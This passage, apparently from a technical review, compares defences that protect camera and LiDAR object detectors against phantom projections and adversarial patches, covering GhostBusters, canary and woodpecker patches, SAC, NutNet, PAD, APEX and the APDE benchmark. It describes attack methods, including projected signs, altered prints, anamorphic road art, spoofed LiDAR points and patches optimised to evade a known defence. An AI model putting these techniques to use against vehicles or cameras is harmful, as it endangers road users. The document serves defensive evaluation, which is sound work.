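The patent application gives the share of phantoms that each combination of networks caught when the decision threshold was set to produce no false alarms on the test images:

| Networks | True positive rate at zero false alarms |
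|---|---|
| Context only | 0.049 |
| Surface only | 0.796 |
| Depth only | 0.150 |
| Surface and light | 0 |
| Context and surface | 0.986 |
| Surface and depth | 0.990 |
| Context, surface and light | 0.667 |
| Surface, light and depth | 0.993 |
| All four | 0.994 |

With the threshold set to avoid all false alarms, the surface network catches 79.6% of phantoms by itself but none when combined with the light network. That threshold has to be above the score of the most phantom-like real sign in the test, so the rates can depend on a few unusual signs. If one real sign scores as high as the highest-scoring phantom, the detector can't catch any phantoms without a false alarm. This probably happened with the surface and light combination. Adding light to context and surface also made the result much worse.

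Small differences in the table therefore mean little. Removing the context network from the full module lowers the rate by 0.001, which is at most about five test images. Nassi and colleagues take the result for all four networks as evidence that each one contributes something unique. The evidence is strongest for the depth network, since every set of three networks that included it caught at least 98.7% of phantoms, while the one set of three without it caught 66.7%.

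They also compared GhostBusters with a single network trained on the same task. In their 2023 article, the single network caught 97.6% of phantoms at zero false alarms, against 99.4% for GhostBusters, so it missed four times as many (2.4% against 0.6%). The patent application reports only 90.6% for the single network. GhostBusters' four networks did better in both comparisons, but the size of the advantage differs, so the smaller one is safer to assume. In both, they set the threshold on the same images they used to measure the result. The zero false alarms therefore result from how they set the threshold and do not show that the rate would be zero on other roads.

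### Seven sign detectors and the 0.01% figure

Nassi and colleagues next tested seven sign detectors to measure how often a phantom got past both the detector and GhostBusters. Without GhostBusters, the attack success rate (the share of phantoms the detector accepted as real signs) ranged from 81.2% to 99.7% and averaged about 90%. They then added GhostBusters at two decision thresholds, the default of 0.5 and one tuned for each detector to give zero false alarms. On average, the success rate fell below 1%.

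The detector that cropped the signs for training was a Faster R-CNN built on Inception ResNet V2, the most accurate model in *Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for traffic sign detection systems* (Arcos García, Álvarez García and Soria Morillo, 2018). That study adapted Faster R-CNN, R-FCN, SSD and YOLO V2 to traffic signs, using several underlying networks, and the seven detectors probably came from it too. An R-FCN built on ResNet 101 gave the best balance of accuracy and speed, and an SSD built on MobileNet was the fastest and smallest. Accuracy on real signs gives a detector little protection against phantoms, since a good phantom has the shape and colours that the detector has learned to find.

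Nassi and colleagues also report that GhostBusters cut the success rate from 81.2–99.7% to 0.01%. This is hard to reconcile with the true positive rate of 0.994. A phantom succeeds only if it fools both the detector and GhostBusters. If GhostBusters misses 0.6% of phantoms, the combined success rate should be about 0.6% for the most easily fooled detector (99.7% × 0.6%) and 0.5% for the least (81.2% × 0.6%), both at least 48 times the reported 0.01%.

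The default threshold of 0.5 might catch more phantoms than the tuned one while raising some false alarms, but this doesn't fully explain the gap. The test set had only 5,108 images, including the real signs, so even one missed phantom would give a rate of about 0.02%, which is already above 0.01%. The 0.01% may come from a confusion of units. Written as a proportion and rounded to two decimal places, 0.6% becomes 0.01, which someone could easily mistake for 0.01%. Whatever the cause, 0.5% to 0.6% is the better estimate of the share of phantoms that get through at zero observed false alarms, and it agrees with the "below 1%" average.

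### What GhostBusters was not trained on

The training and test images came from the same drives and the same kind of projection. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so splitting them at random would put close copies of the training images in the test set. The patent application reports that the test set also included some surfaces that were not in the training set, which helps, but it gives no separate result for them. A separate result would best indicate how well the module works on a new wall.

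The data also don't include either of the phantoms in the Tesla demonstrations. GhostBusters was trained on traffic signs projected onto surfaces at night, whereas the Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian and stopped for a sign on a television screen. The patent application also covers pedestrians and vehicles, but the reported results are only for signs. A screen has no brick or leaf texture for the surface network to detect, and it is unknown how well the other three networks would work on one.

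Other phantoms use no light source. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes hiding a road sign in a printed advertisement, for example by breaking into a printing house's network and altering the file before printing. The printed sign reflects light like any other print, so the light network may have little evidence to use. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic road art, a distorted drawing that looks like a solid object from the right viewpoint, to make detectors report vehicles that are not there. A vehicle on a road is in a plausible place, so a context check alone would be unlikely to reject it. Depth is more promising, because a flat drawing of a car and a solid car move differently between frames. Depth is weaker evidence against a phantom sign, since real signs are flat too.

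Optimised patches are another gap. A patch made for an appearing attack need not look like the object that the detector reports, and a printed one has ordinary paper texture and lighting. The context network could still reject a patch in an odd place, but GhostBusters had no optimised patches in its training data. Nassi and colleagues tried eight white-box attacks on the module, and the four networks together resisted them better than any one network alone.

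No improvement in training would help GhostBusters against hiding attacks, because if a patch makes the detector miss a pedestrian, there is no detection to check. Altering attacks are also a problem. If a sticker makes the detector label a real stop sign as a speed limit sign, the sign should still pass all four checks, because GhostBusters judges whether the object is real, not whether the label is right.

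### Defensive patches: canary and woodpecker

One way to check for hidden objects is to look at the boxes the detector discarded, because a hiding patch often lowers an object's score without erasing it. YOLOv8, for example, normally reports an object only if its class score is at least 0.25, and a person hidden by a patch may still have a box that scores 0.1. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) search for these boxes with a minimum score of 0.05 for YOLO detectors and 0.075 for Faster R-CNN. They then paste a small patch of their own on or near each box and run the detector again.

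One defence runs the detector twice, the second time after adding defensive patches to the image. It uses two kinds of patch. A canary is a picture of something unlikely to appear in the scene, such as a zebra, optimised so that the detector finds it in a clean image but misses it when an adversarial patch is nearby. If the second run misses the canary, the defence raises an alarm. A woodpecker starts as random noise and is optimised to counteract the attack. The defence also raises an alarm if the second run detects a person that the first run did not.

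The training objectives are simple. For the canary, Feng and colleagues minimise

L = λ · L_clean − L_attacked

where each term on the right measures the detector's error on the canary, in clean and in attacked images. The minus sign rewards a canary that the detector fails to find under attack. They set λ to 2, because a canary that is too fragile also disappears from clean images and raises false alarms. A higher λ would make it sturdier but might cause it to survive some attacks.

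For the woodpecker, the objective is

L = λ · L_clean + L_attacked

where the errors are now on the real objects and λ is 1. Both terms are positive because the detector should find the objects whether or not there is an attack.

Feng and colleagues tested the patches on 8,760 attacked images and 6,071 clean ones, with five detectors and four kinds of attack. Only one kind of attack was used in training for each detector. They also ran five earlier defences on the same images. One of these, UDF, surrounds the image with a frame of optimised pixels. The F1 scores in this table measure how well each defence spots attacked images:

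| Defence | False alarm rate (per clean image) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | 4.9% | 0.948 |
| Woodpecker | 1.4% | 0.885 |
| Canary, then woodpecker | 5.5% | 0.964 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 5.8% | 0.622 |
| UDF | 5.3% | 0.749 |
| DetectorGuard | 15.5% | 0.458 |
| ObjectSeeker | 28.2% | 0.807 |
| Segment and Complete | 0.4% | 0.445 |

The combination has the best F1 score. Judging by the scores, it caught roughly 95% of attacks, against about 80% for the woodpecker alone. But more than half of the test images contained an attack, so F1 is a poor guide for a camera that hardly ever sees one. False alarms matter more for such a camera, and the woodpecker raises about a quarter as many as the combination. Even so, at ten images a second, about the speed Feng and colleagues report for their method, the woodpecker's 1.4% false alarm rate comes to around 500 flagged images an hour.

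The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the scene. The defence acts only when the detector's output contains suppressed boxes, so it cannot raise a false alarm without them. Feng and colleagues found such boxes in 15.5% of the clean images, often because part of a person was small or blurred. If nearly all the false alarms came from those images, the canary wrongly flagged about a third of them and the woodpecker about one in eleven. A camera that watches a distant crowd would therefore raise false alarms much more often than the average.

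For each indoor or outdoor scene in their own photographs, Feng and colleagues trained new defensive patches on 20 randomly chosen images and their attacked versions. With these patches, none of the alarms in their tests on YOLOv2 were false. Training for one scene suits a fixed surveillance camera better than a car, whose surroundings keep changing. The patches also work best on the type of object they were trained for. When Feng and colleagues protected bicycles with a canary trained on people, its F1 fell from 0.920 to 0.786.

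An attacker who knows the defence's canary and its position can often get past the defence. Feng and colleagues optimised new adversarial patches against a giraffe canary that was always placed to the left of the suppressed box, and got past the defence in 338 of 488 images. Against a woodpecker in the same fixed position, they succeeded in 228. They then had the defence pick a giraffe, an elephant or a zebra at random and place it randomly on the left or right. No adversarial patch got past this version, even after more than 900 hours of computation. Choosing the woodpecker's side at random also stopped every attack.

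Those attacks tried to beat all the arrangements at once. An attacker could instead optimise against a single arrangement and hope that the defence uses it. For the canary, an attack that succeeds 69% of the time against one arrangement, which is used one time in six, would get through on about one image in nine. On video, the defence could choose again for each frame and would probably detect the attack soon, but the risk is considerable for a system that acts on a single image.

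An attacker can also try to push the suppressed box below the lower limit, so that the defence has nowhere to put its patches. In 40 test images, this required an adversarial patch almost five times as large on average, slightly larger than the object it was hiding. A patch that size is easy for a person to notice, though it might pass as a poster or a printed coat.

### Motion, context and shadows

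Other checks compare the detector's output with something the attacker may find harder to control. PercepGuard, which Man and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses motion to catch altering attacks. It follows an object's bounding box over several frames, and a recurrent neural network predicts the object's class from the way the box moves and changes shape. If the network predicts "car" but the detector's label is "pedestrian", PercepGuard raises an alarm.

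Feng and colleagues tested PercepGuard on 147 driving sequences in which they had made YOLOv3 label cars as pedestrians. Its F1 was 0.781, while their own defences scored between 0.812 and 0.834. They gave no false alarm rate for PercepGuard, and it can't be worked out from F1 alone. If the test had equal numbers of attacked and clean sequences, a defence that raised an alarm on every sequence would score 0.667, so a defence scoring 0.781 could still raise many false alarms.

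PercepGuard's usefulness also depends on which labels the attacker swaps. Cars and pedestrians move differently, but stop signs and speed limit signs both stand still, and their boxes grow similarly as the camera approaches. Motion is therefore unlikely to reveal an attack that swaps one sign for another, or a phantom sign on a wall. Wu and colleagues' defence watches for tracked objects that suddenly vanish, but a hiding attack that works from the first frame leaves no track to check.

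Context checks test whether an object belongs where the detector found it. They can in principle catch any appearing attack, whether the attacker used a projector or an optimised patch, because the evidence comes from the surroundings and not from the object. But context can be weak evidence on its own. GhostBusters' context network caught only 4.9% of phantoms at zero false alarms. Real signs turn up in unusual places, such as on temporary stands at roadworks, and a threshold that accepts them all will accept most phantoms too. An attacker can also choose a plausible place. Combining context with the surface network, however, raised the share of phantoms caught from 79.6% to 98.6%.

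A check can also look for signs of a particular attack method. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* describes using a projector to create a "ghost", an unwanted patch of light in the camera's image that changes what the system recognises. The countermeasure tests whether a ghost overlaps each detected object, and uses consistency over space and time to reduce false alarms. Its worst equal error rate was 5%, meaning that at the threshold where both error rates are the same, it would wrongly flag one clean case in twenty and miss one attack in twenty. A car would need a threshold that gives fewer false alarms, and would therefore miss more attacks.

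Detections from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, can be checked too. An attacker can send false return pulses to make a LiDAR-based detector report an object that is not there. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) detects these fakes using the fact that a real object blocks the laser and leaves an almost empty region behind it, like a shadow. Hau and colleagues found such shadows for 98.3% of objects in 120 street scenes. Their method calculates where each reported object's shadow should be and scores the measurements inside it, giving more weight to points near the object and the centre line. At a decision threshold of 0.2, it flagged 94% of fake objects. It also flagged 6.9% of real ones, usually because points from a larger object behind had fallen into the shadow. If errors were independent, a scene with ten real objects would have about a 50%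 chance of at least one false alarm. Hau and colleagues put the effective range at 10 metres, because laser points further away are so sparse that an attacker who can fake 200 of them could also imitate a shadow. An attacker could also add false points behind a real pedestrian to make the pedestrian look fake. To counter this, a second classifier examines how the points in a suspicious shadow cluster. If the shadow starts out empty, as is typical, the attacker would need at least 200 false points to fool this classifier.

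## Defences that find and remove patches from the image

A validation module can reject a false detection or raise an alarm, but it usually can't recover a pedestrian that a patch has hidden. Defences that edit the image try to do this by finding the patch, removing it, and passing the edited image to an unchanged detector, which may then find the pedestrian. The same edit can stop an appearing attack, because it removes the pattern that the detector would have reported as an object.

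### Score, threshold, erase

These defences follow roughly the same procedure. A scoring method gives each pixel or region a number for how much it resembles part of a patch. A decision threshold converts the scores into a mask M̂, which is 1 wherever the score is too high and 0 elsewhere. The defence then builds the image that the detector will receive:

x̂ = (1 − M̂) ⊙ x + M̂ ⊙ r

Here x is the camera image and r is the filling, which may be plain black, plain grey or newly painted content. The formula is the same as the one for adding a patch, except that the defender chooses the pixels.

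On a clean image, M̂ should be 0 everywhere. If it isn't, the defence erases part of a real scene, and the detector still returns an ordinary list of boxes, from which a pedestrian may be missing. A defence that raises alarms leaves a record of the false ones, but with an erasing defence an engineer has to log the mask or also run the detector on the unedited image to find these errors. *Segment and Complete* notes that its mask could also trigger an alert. Recording the masked area in every frame would add little overhead and would directly measure false alarms on roads with no attacks.

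Filling in the removed patch can itself cause false detections. Ma and colleagues show photographs from APRICOT in which the defence PAD located the patches and blacked them out, but Faster R-CNN and SSD reported the black areas as objects. Across three detectors, PAD cut the targeted attack success rate from 8.2% to 1.7% but the untargeted rate only from 42.4% to 33.8%. The detectors rarely reported the object the attacker had chosen, but they often still reported something in its place. The filling seems to matter less for hiding attacks. Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and repainted areas for nine defences and found that black did slightly better than grey, while repainting helped some defences and hurt others.

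### Learning what patches look like

SAC, the defence in *Segment and Complete*, scores pixels with a U-Net, a network that returns a probability for every pixel of an image. The U-Net first learned from 55,000 images with patches of 100 by 100 pixels, optimised against the detector. In a second round of training, the patches targeted the U-Net itself. An optimiser adjusted each one until the U-Net failed to mark it, and the U-Net then learned to mark it after all. This round needs neither the detector nor any object labels, because the training program knows where it placed the patch. The objective is

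λ · L_clean + (1 − λ) · L_attacked

where each term measures the pixel-by-pixel error of the U-Net's output. The first term penalises marks on clean images. With λ at 0.3, attacked images carry more than twice the weight of clean ones.

A threshold of 0.5 turns the probabilities into a first mask, which may have holes or ragged edges. Shape completion repairs it. For a square patch with sides of s pixels, SAC compares the first mask with every s by s square in the image and counts the pixels in which the two differ (the Hamming distance). It accepts a square if the count is at most γ · s², where γ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The final mask is the union of all accepted squares. Because the true patch is one of the candidate squares, the final mask is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the first mask differs from that square in at most γ · s² pixels.

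To keep its guarantee, SAC also masks some clean pixels around the patch. Take a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, a γ of 0.1 and a first mask that matches the patch exactly. A square shifted sideways by five pixels misses 500 patch pixels and adds 500 clean ones, which is exactly the 1,000 that γ permits. The final mask therefore extends five pixels beyond the patch on every side and covers about 20% more area than the patch. Because the result depends strongly on γ, SAC starts with a low value and raises it only until some mask appears, or until it reaches a maximum and concludes that there is no patch. The guarantee then holds only up to the γ at which the search stopped. For patches of unknown size, SAC takes the union over several sizes (25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels for COCO). For unknown shapes, it adds the first mask to the completed one.

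On 1,000 COCO images, a 100 by 100 patch lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 49.0 to 14.4, and SAC restored it to 45.0. SAC left mAP on clean images unchanged at 49.0. When the attacker also optimised against the defence, mAP reached only 18.7 with the U-Net from the first round of training. The second round, which trained the U-Net on patches made to escape it, raised mAP to 40.5, and shape completion raised it to 44.0. Most of SAC's robustness to this attack therefore comes from the second round.

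Other defences also learn from examples of patches. According to *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), PatchZero uses a larger segmentation network than SAC, with more than 25 million parameters compared with about one million, and a different network for each task. Ad-YOLO adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLO detector can report. NAPGuard is a separate detector, trained with a method aimed at patches that look like ordinary pictures. It draws boxes around patches, so its masks are rectangles, which fit a round or dog-shaped patch badly.

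All of these defences depend on their training examples. The obvious risks are false alarms on clean images with patch-like content, such as posters and brightly printed clothes, and missed attacks when a patch is unlike any in the training set.

### Measuring gradients and entropy

Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) needs no training. The colours in many patches change sharply from one pixel to the next. LGS measures these changes, the image gradients, and smooths the regions where they are strongest. Leaves, gravel and lettering also have strong gradients, so LGS smooths them too, which explains much of the accuracy the detector loses on clean images.

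Jedi measures entropy, which is high when the pixel values in a small window are varied and hard to predict. With p_k as the share of pixels in brightness band k, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Jedi finds the windows of the image with the highest entropy. Entropy is 0 for a window of uniform grey and 4 bits for one whose pixels are spread evenly over 16 brightness bands. Jedi then completes the outline of the patch with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. Finally, Jedi fills the area from the edge inwards, setting each pixel to a weighted sum of the pixels around it.

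An attacker can avoid both cues by making a smoother patch. Smooth patches are already common, because many attacks penalise differences between neighbouring pixels to help the patch survive printing and photography. According to Lin and colleagues, Jedi also has difficulty with complex backgrounds. *AntiStyler*, a 2026 defence, uses another statistical sign of attack, masking pixels with a "random" style and then cleaning up the mask with spatial filters.

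### Rebuilding the image and comparing

A defence can also model clean images and treat whatever does not fit as a patch. NutNet, by Lin and colleagues, divides an image of 416 by 416 pixels into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 and passes each block through an autoencoder with only about 5,000 parameters. It flags blocks that the autoencoder rebuilds badly as suspicious.

An autoencoder trained only on clean images tends to learn to copy any input, including patches. To prevent this in NutNet, Lin and colleagues pasted blocks of random noise, scaled and stretched into different patterns, onto clean training images. They trained the autoencoder to rebuild the clean images accurately and to turn the noisy ones into pure noise, so NutNet needs no real patches for training.

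NutNet then applies two thresholds. A block becomes suspicious if its average error exceeds κ₁, and a pixel becomes suspicious if its own error exceeds κ₂. NutNet erases only the suspicious pixels inside suspicious blocks:

M̂ = m₁ ⊙ m₂

The block mask m₁ alone would have a staircase outline and erase clean pixels around the patch. The pixel mask m₂ alone would leave scattered holes in clean parts of the image, because the autoencoder rebuilds some clean pixels poorly too.

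The operator can also trade blocked attacks against false alarms by changing the block size. Lin and colleagues found that effective patches are usually at least a thirtieth of the image height, or about 14 pixels here, so they used 13-pixel blocks. Blocks of 26 or 52 pixels produce fewer false alarms but can miss small patches. Small blocks also give the defence more chances to make an error. If a defence with 13-pixel blocks wrongly flags one clean block in a thousand, it alters about one block per clean image.

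On average, NutNet raised AP under hiding attacks from 49.3 to 72.6. Under appearing attacks, where lower AP is better, it cut AP from 80.1 to 2.0. Lin and colleagues report a 0.4% loss on clean images and an 8% increase in running time.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, can do the rebuilding in more detail. DIFFender uses one with two text prompts, one to locate the patch and one to restore the area. DISPATCH, the defence of Ma and colleagues, rebuilds the whole image. It divides the image into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells, has the diffusion model repaint the white cells from the black ones and then the black cells from the white, and combines the repainted cells. DISPATCH then measures how far each pixel's colour has changed, smooths these differences, and sorts the pixels into a low-change and a high-change group with k-means, a standard clustering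 algorithm. Pixels in the high-change group take their repainted values, and the rest keep their original ones.

Ma and colleagues present it as an advantage that nobody has to choose a threshold for DISPATCH. But k-means always makes two groups, so DISPATCH replaces some pixels in practically every image, clean or not. This does little harm because the replacement usually resembles the original. DISPATCH changed harmless regions by a mean squared error of 0.0024 on pixel values between 0 and 1, compared with 0.0011 for NutNet and 0.0066 for PAD, yet it had the highest clean mAP of the three.

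That result may depend on the diffusion model and the detectors all having been trained on COCO. Ma and colleagues suggest that repainting pulls an image closer to what the detectors learned from. A detector trained on other data might not gain. With larger cells, repainting can erase a small object, and in one example it visibly damaged a person's head and feet. With cells half the default width, the diffusion model has too little context, and Faster R-CNN's clean mAP fell from 96.5 to 88.5. DISPATCH takes 0.32 seconds per image, which suits recorded surveillance video better than driving.

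### Borrowing a general segmentation model

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) divides an image into regions with precise outlines, whatever the regions contain. It does not identify which regions are adversarial patches, so a defence that uses it needs another way to decide which regions to remove.

In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) use two properties that they consider inherent to patches to find them. Semantic independence means that a patch's content is unrelated to its surroundings, and spatial heterogeneity means that the patch area differs in character from the rest of the image. PAD needs no training on patches and does not depend on their shape, size or number.

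PAD's precise outlines help it remove a patch cleanly, but they also make its errors worse. Like a patch, a person in front of a plain wall differs from the surroundings, and SAM outlines people well, so one wrong decision can remove the whole person. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD was prone to mistaking people for patches in their tests with printed patches and a camera.

In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (2026), Wang, Ni and colleagues describe APEX, which extends this approach to patches that are small, irregular or similar to the background. They say such patches escape because the statistics of the whole image mask the signal from a small area. APEX therefore first runs the detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1 and crops out the resulting boxes. Like the defence of Feng and colleagues, it relies on the low-scoring box that a hidden person usually keeps, so that the crop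 contains both the person and the patch. At this threshold, YOLOv3 found 97% of the people in INRIA-Person, a collection of pedestrian photographs, but only 81% of those in COCO. If no box covers a patch, APEX never examines it.

For each crop, APEX computes two heatmaps. For the first, it blurs the crop, which weakens natural texture more than it weakens the bold shapes in a patch. It then measures how well each small window predicts its neighbour, using mutual information:

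MI(P, Q) = Σ p(u, v) log [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ]

Here p(u, v) is the share of positions at which window P has brightness u while window Q has brightness v, and p(u) and p(v) are the shares for each window alone. Neighbouring windows in a natural scene usually share a lot of information, but the value drops at a patch. APEX weights the result by local entropy. The second heatmap marks where edge direction or strength changes abruptly, measured at three scales.

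APEX averages the two heatmaps and marks every pixel above the 85th percentile. About 15% of the pixels in a crop exceed this relative threshold even if the crop contains no patch, so the later steps have to prevent false alarms. APEX drops small isolated spots and removes a SAM region only if the marked pixels cover at least 70% of it. It then enlarges the final mask slightly and repaints the area with LaMa, an existing model for filling gaps in images.

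Wang and colleagues tested APEX on five detectors. These are some of their mAP figures for Faster R-CNN under four of the attacks:

| Attack | No defence | SAC | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (noise-like) | 43.8 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| TC-EGA (clothing texture) | 48.9 | 81.9 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 28.2 | 49.6 | 60.9 | 71.4 |
| LAP (cartoon-like) | 18.9 | 48.9 | 57.5 | 65.4 |

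APEX's advantage is largest for patches that resemble ordinary pictures, but it also raises more false alarms on them than on noise-like patches. Wang and colleagues count a false positive when the wrongly marked pixels exceed a set share of the image. The false positive rate was 5.6% for noise-like patches, 11.5% for natural-looking ones and 19.5% for infrared images. It was 27.5% on abstract paintings with added patches, a hard case because brushwork can look like a patch. Without the edge heatmap, the rate for noise-like patches rose to 24.0%. All these images contained patches, so the rates do not show how often APEX erases part of a clean scene.

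The full procedure takes 6.9 to 9.2 seconds per image. Wang and colleagues reduced the average to 1.2 seconds by dividing the images among eight graphics cards. This processes more images per minute but does not shorten the wait for each image, and a car needs the result for the current frame.

### The APDE benchmark

Each of these defences looks strong in its own paper. To compare them under equal conditions, Zheng and colleagues built the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset. They took 1,000 photographs of people from INRIA-Person and COCO and generated patches with 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. Eight methods produced a patch for every detector, and the other five produced six more, for a total of 94. Applying each patch to the 1,000 photographs gave 94,000 attacked images of 416 by 416 pixels. In the hiding attacks, every person in an image carries a patch, and the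 attacks are white-box.

They tested 11 defences. Two of them, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, come with proofs and appear only in a separate comparison with limited numbers of patches. This table gives the other nine defences' AP for detecting people when hiding attacks are used. Zmask masks image areas that cause abnormally strong activity inside the network. The figures in brackets are for the most damaging attack.

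| Defence | Mean, 11 detectors | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 16.6 | 46.4 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 (55.8) | 69.2 (66.3) | 84.0 (75.1) | 0.07 |
| PAD | 76.1 (41.0) | 69.2 (62.0) | 80.1 (67.7) | 32 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 (46.9) | 65.5 (47.7) | 85.8 (75.5) | 0.46 |
| LGS | 71.6 (29.6) | 64.9 (49.4) | 80.6 (55.9) | 0.83 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 (26.6) | 48.5 (37.4) | 72.8 (60.0) | 0.06 |
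| SAC | 60.9 (20.6) | 46.8 (23.7) | 65.8 (54.1) | 0.04 |
| Jedi | 58.9 (19.0) | 47.5 (40.9) | 68.1 (57.7) | 3.4 |
| Zmask | 56.7 (6.4) | 56.7 (42.8) | 62.3 (44.9) | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 (12.0) | 50.8 (39.7) | 68.9 (56.3) | 12 |

The top three defences have averages within a point of each other, but they differ more in their worst cases and running times. NutNet has the best worst-case result and is more than 400 times as fast as PAD. Every defence in the table protected Faster R-CNN better than SSD, partly because Faster R-CNN is also better at finding people when there is no attack.

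The 71.6 for LGS is for a modified version of the defence. Zheng and colleagues used LGS only to locate patches and then filled the areas as they did for the other defences, because smoothing does little to a patch that is already smooth. They also rebuilt parts of DIFFender because its published code was incomplete, and the original might do better.

The ranking also changes with the test. Ma and colleagues used three detectors, three attacks and weaker patches that left the undefended detectors at 68.6 mAP. PAD raised this to 87.2, Jedi to 83.4, NutNet to 81.2 and SAC to 70.1. PAD is near the top and SAC near the bottom in both studies, but Jedi is 2.2 points ahead of NutNet in this one and almost 18 points behind it in the other.

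To test defences against appearing attacks, Zheng and colleagues placed patches that imitate a person in images without people, and measured AP for the class "person". NutNet and PAD reduced it to 0, a perfect score, on all six detectors tested. With Ad-YOLO it rose on five of the six, for example from 10.6 to 13.3 on Faster R-CNN. PAD's result here is consistent with its 33.8% on APRICOT, because a black rectangle that the detector reports as some other object is a failure under APRICOT's untargeted rule but does not affect the AP for people.

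All these results are for attackers who ignored the defence. When the attackers knew about it, Zheng and colleagues found SAC easy to bypass and PAD still fairly robust.

### What the defences cost on clean images

In their supplement, Zheng and colleagues ran the nine defences on the same kind of photographs without patches. The drop in AP shows the harm from false alarms:

| Defence | Mean, 11 detectors | SSD | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv7 |
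|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 81.3 | 96.9 | 95.6 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 81.3 | 96.9 | 95.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.7 | 81.3 | 96.9 | 95.6 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 81.3 | 96.9 | 95.6 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 80.0 | 96.8 | 90.6 |
| Zmask | 91.0 | 79.7 | 95.6 | 93.4 |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 79.4 | 95.6 | 87.2 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 75.9 | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| LGS | 86.6 | 73.9 | 92.8 | 89.0 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 84.3 |

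The three defences that learned from examples of patches did almost no harm on clean images, and NAPGuard also gave strong protection. SAC probably did little harm because it marks very little in any image, which would also explain its weak protection. The results of Feng and colleagues are consistent with this, since SAC had both the lowest false alarm rate in their comparison (0.4% of clean images) and the lowest F1 score.

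NutNet examines the image without consulting the detector, so it presumably erased the same pixels for all eleven detectors. Yet on clean images Faster R-CNN lost 1.4 points and YOLOv7 lost 8.4. Some detectors tolerate small holes in a person much better than others do, so a clean-image result for one detector is a poor guide to the result for another. Under attack, YOLOv7 averaged 65.1 without a defence, 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with DIFFender, so both defences did it more harm than good.

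Published estimates also disagree on how much accuracy a detector loses on clean images with the same defence. With NutNet, the loss was 0.4% according to its inventors and 3.3 points according to Zheng and colleagues, while Ma and colleagues measured a gain of 0.4 points. With SAC, there was no loss in the APDE tests, but Ma and colleagues measured a loss of 1.5 points, and their examples include clean regions that SAC mistook for patches. Image size, detector software and defence settings could all contribute to these differences, so operators have to measure the loss on their own cameras and detector.

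Whether a defence is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a point of AP counts the same with and without an attack. NutNet gains 45.8 points under attack and loses 3.3 on clean images, so it is worth using only if more than about 7% of images contain an attack. For LGS the figure is about 13%. NAPGuard loses 0.02 points on clean images and breaks even at about one attacked image in 2,300. This calculation is crude, because an attacker can choose a moment when a missed person does the most harm. It still strongly favours defences that lose almost no AP on clean images, since most cameras will hardly ever record a patch.

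### Why precise masks did not give the best protection

Researchers often judge these defences by how well the mask matches the true patch. Zheng and colleagues calculated this in two ways. For image n, let TPₙ be the number of patch pixels that the defence marked, FPₙ the clean pixels it marked by mistake, and FNₙ the patch pixels it missed. Then

NmIoU = (1/N) Σ TPₙ / (TPₙ + FPₙ + FNₙ)

SmIoU = Σ TPₙ / Σ (TPₙ + FPₙ + FNₙ)

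NmIoU averages the overlap of each of the N images, so every image counts equally. SmIoU adds up the pixels over all images before calculating the overlap, so images with large patches or large errors count for more.

Suppose a defence is tested on two images, each with a patch of 1,000 pixels. In the first, it marks exactly the patch, an overlap of 1. In the second, it marks the patch and 18,000 clean pixels, an overlap of about 0.05. NmIoU is the mean of the two overlaps, 0.53, but SmIoU is 2,000 ÷ 20,000, or 0.10. A SmIoU far below NmIoU can therefore be a sign that a defence sometimes marks large areas of clean background. PAD's SmIoU is far below its NmIoU, while SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and NutNet have a higher SmIoU than NmIoU. For SAC, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to small masks that stay mostly within the patch, and to large patches being easier to find.

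The comparison is only a rough guide to false alarms. Missing a few very large patches would also pull SmIoU below NmIoU, while false positive pixels spread evenly over all images may not have that effect. The comparison does not suggest a false alarm problem for NutNet, but the supplement lists it among the defences that tend to mistake background for a patch, and its clean AP supports this. Both scores also come from attacked images only.

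Neither score predicted how well a defence protected the detection of people. NAPGuard located patches most accurately by a wide margin, but NutNet, which located them with only average accuracy, had the lowest attack success rate. Against patches from the T-SEA attack, SAC, Ad-YOLO and PAD had nearly equal SmIoU scores of 21 to 24, but the AP for people after the defence was 49, 56 and 74 respectively. Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch against AdvPatch. Jedi located 48% of the patches with an IoU above 0.5 and SAC 38%, but Faster R-CNN reached 84.2 mAP with SAC and 73.8 with Jedi.

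The likely reason is that overlap counts every pixel equally, while some pixels affect the detector more than others. A mask can stop an attack by destroying only part of the pattern. Marking a strip of pavement lowers the overlap as much as missing an equal area of the patch, but only missing the patch helps the attacker. Overlap also doesn't measure how much of the person remains visible. Zheng and colleagues found that defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but protected people less well against them, probably because removing a large patch leaves less of the person to detect. They conclude that defences should be compared by the AP of the attacked object.

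### Natural-looking patches and retraining

Some attacks use an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. GNAP and DM-NAP both produced pictures of dogs in these tests. This table gives the AP for people before and after each defence, with AdvPatch, a noise-like patch, for comparison:

| Defence | AdvPatch | GNAP | DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| SAC | 52.4 | 73.5 | 71.4 |
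| Ad-YOLO | 57.3 | 75.5 | 72.2 |
| DIFFender | 51.6 | 67.5 | 72.1 |
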